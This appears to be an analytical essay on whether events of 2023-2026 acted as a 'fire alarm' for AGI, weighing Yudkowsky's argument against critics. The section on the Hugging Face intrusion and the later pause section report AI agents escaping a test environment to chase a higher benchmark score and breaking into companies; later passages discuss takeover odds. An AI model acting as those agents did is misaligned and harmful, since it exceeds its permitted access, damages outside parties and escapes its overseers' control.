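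These letters made it much safer to talk about the danger. A politician who worried about extinction could now point out that people building the technology shared the worry. But the sentence gave no date, so someone could sign it and still think AGI was fifty years off. Other researchers, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, said the March letter spread hype and distracted from harm AI was already doing. That year, researchers' median date for AI that could do every task moved closer, but only to 2047, which was still too far away for most people to treat as an emergency.

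### The Hugging Face intrusion

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a locked test environment and reached the open internet. They broke into at least two companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

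Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, admitted that his company had had similar but less serious incidents. He estimated that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

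The intrusion frightened the people who run AI companies more than any essay had, but it was better evidence that they couldn't control their current AI than that AGI was near. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the year's hacks might reflect either uncontrollable technology or "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence". Anyone who accepted the second, less alarming explanation could conclude that the companies only needed better security.

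### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The number of signers later reached 1,386. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" it. One signer added that the leading companies were very close to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

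The letter partly worked as an alarm in Yudkowsky's sense. An employee with private doubts could now see that more than a thousand people in the industry shared them, and each of them could see the same list. But the joint statement did not say that AGI was near, and the signers wanted the option to slow down later. OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company, but the statement the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) says the world will need to slow AI "at some point in the future".

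The signers also said that no company or country wants to slow down alone, a reason for inaction that has little to do with embarrassment. Suppose two companies each value the outcome at 3 if both slow down and at 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 instead of 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and making the danger common knowledge doesn't solve it.

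An alarm could help if it changed what the companies wanted. Suppose each became so worried that racing ahead alone had a payoff of only 2. Each would then prefer to slow down if it expected the other to do the same, and a public signal could give both that confidence. Otherwise they would need an enforceable agreement. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks such an agreement could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

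### Amodei's essay and the White House accord

In January 2026, Amodei warned of "real danger" from superhuman AI in a 38-page essay, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, partly with its own help, and that the Hugging Face intrusion had shown what badly behaved agents could do.

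Amodei wanted independent evaluators working inside AI companies, an agreement among companies in democratic countries to limit the pace of progress, and eventually an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observes that this would let outsiders check Anthropic's work without slowing it down. Competitors who wanted to agree on a slower pace would need the US government to exempt them from antitrust law.

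Altman, Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis soon expressed support, and Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too. This looks like the gradual process Grace described, but it did not extend to governments. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. According to Alberto, some readers thought the essay was marketing for Anthropic's coming stock-market listing.

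On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* describes it as a promise to "self-police". Trump said the same day that he would never "stifle" AI. A few years earlier it would have been strange for a president to sign anything with superintelligence in its title. The accord is therefore good evidence that the subject has become respectable, but no evidence that the government thought AI should slow down.

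### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after one of them got out of its restricted environment and reached the internet. The company says this came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Anthropic's main pause came later and didn't follow a particular failure. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work wasn't going well enough. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called a six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in Anthropic's internal systems.

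Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. If Anthropic finished a model every three months, a 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of this work about 15 percent of the time, and a 60-day wait about two-thirds of the time. Its researchers could still use the previous model during the wait.

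An alarm is supposed to make people act, and here companies did. OpenAI was responding to specific failures, while Anthropic was closer to responding to AGI itself, since Amodei said AI could build its successors without people "in the near future". Investors did not seem to punish Anthropic, which had been listed on the stock market for 11 days. Its shares rose almost 16 percent on the day of the announcement, though possibly for other reasons. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls the standard of safety Anthropic is aiming for "woefully inadequate".

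### Superintelligence in the headlines

On November 21, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge said he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. This conjecture about prime numbers had been unsolved for 167 years. Mathematicians were still checking the proof when Raj (2026) reported the claim in *Superintelligence is arriving*.

If the proof is correct, it will be a good test of Yudkowsky's view that people can explain away any feat. A sceptic could say that AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answers, so it was always going to succeed early in mathematics. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, instead announced that "superintelligence is arriving". He argued that AI is already intelligent enough to surpass people in every field, but still lacks specialist knowledge, practical infrastructure and experiments. Those could take years to supply,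 so even someone who accepted his argument might not expect superintelligence soon.

Two days after Wang's post, Mills (2026) reported on internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources. Even inside the companies that had the models, some employees wanted to halt training while others thought the problems could be fixed, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that laboratories with unsafe models should be shut down, but also called the fears a distraction. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* also quotes Hinton's warning that Congress has "maybe a year" to act.

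On November 30, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed basing thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI will publish its own progress on it. Companies could agree fairly easily that a model had passed a given perplexity, but they would still have to argue about where to put the threshold because, as Gwern objected years earlier, nobody knows which perplexity brings which ability.

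### Judging the candidates

Here is how each event does on the three conditions for a fire alarm.

| Event | Before AGI | Read alike by nearly everyone | Safe to act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and the 2023 letters | Yes | No, many still thought AGI was decades away | Safer to discuss, but no leading company paused |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Yes, by most definitions | No, it could be bad security | Yes, for fixing security and short pauses |
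| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Yes, by most definitions | Only by some people in the industry | Yes, for asking for a way to slow down |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Disputed | No, Trump and Chinese media rejected it | For company leaders, but much less for governments |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Disputed | No, the signers promised oversight | Yes, for voluntary measures |
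| OpenAI and Anthropic pauses, September to November 2026 | Disputed | No, OpenAI's followed a specific failure | Yes, for delays of weeks |
| Riemann claim and Wang's warning, November 2026 | Disputed | No, the proof was unverified and Huang called such fears a distraction | Increasingly, though most governments had not acted |

The first column is disputed from September on, because Brockman and Huang said that month that AGI already existed. If they were right, anything later came too late to be an alarm.

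None of these events convinced nearly everyone that AGI was near. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey expected AGI in 2050, on a demanding definition. Those experts could have read every document in the table and still thought there was plenty of time. Yudkowsky predicted in 2017 that the signs before AGI would always be arguable. On this reading, his prediction has held up well, because people are still arguing about the signs.

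The warnings can also be judged by how people behaved. Yudkowsky thought fear of looking foolish kept people from acting, and that only an alarm would remove that fear. By late 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly asking for limits on their own products, and more than a thousand employees of those companies and their competitors had asked for a way to slow down. Grace had expected groups to act without an event that everyone interpreted the same way, and these people did.

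Both readings are partly right. Yudkowsky's literal prediction is easy to satisfy, because it holds as long as enough important people disagree, and he never denied that concern could spread. His explanation for inaction, embarrassment, has held up less well. Embarrassment seems to have faded considerably inside AI companies, yet most of the action so far has been delays of a few weeks. Competition now looks like the bigger obstacle, and a fire alarm would not remove it.

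### Yudkowsky and his critics since 2023

In March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that he hadn't signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause because it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argued for an international treaty to stop the race to superintelligence. They think the outcome is easier to predict than the date, so they see no sense in waiting until the date is clear.

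Hanson remained doubtful about FOOM, but in a 2023 blog post, *Foom Liability*, he proposed a rule as a precaution. Developers would pay extra damages when their AI causes harm, depending on how many features the incident shares with a runaway takeoff, such as the AI deceiving its owners or stealing from outsiders. Courts could apply this rule without anyone agreeing that AGI was near. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably have had several of these features, and the extra damages would have given every AI company a reason to be careful.

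Christiano has moved much closer to Yudkowsky on urgency. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that AI development should probably slow down now, so that companies and governments have the security and rules they need to stop later. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about even if companies built AI as fast as they could. He also thinks the Hugging Face intrusion followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't see people as obstacles or try to take over completely.

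In an interview published on November 16, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, as HeadTopics (2026) reported in Japanese. He had argued for years that takeoff would be gradual, but he now expected superintelligence within months once AI began improving AI. He changed his mind because AI had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month and because METR had estimated faster progress at Anthropic. METR could not publish some of the data behind its estimate, so most people cannot check his reasons.
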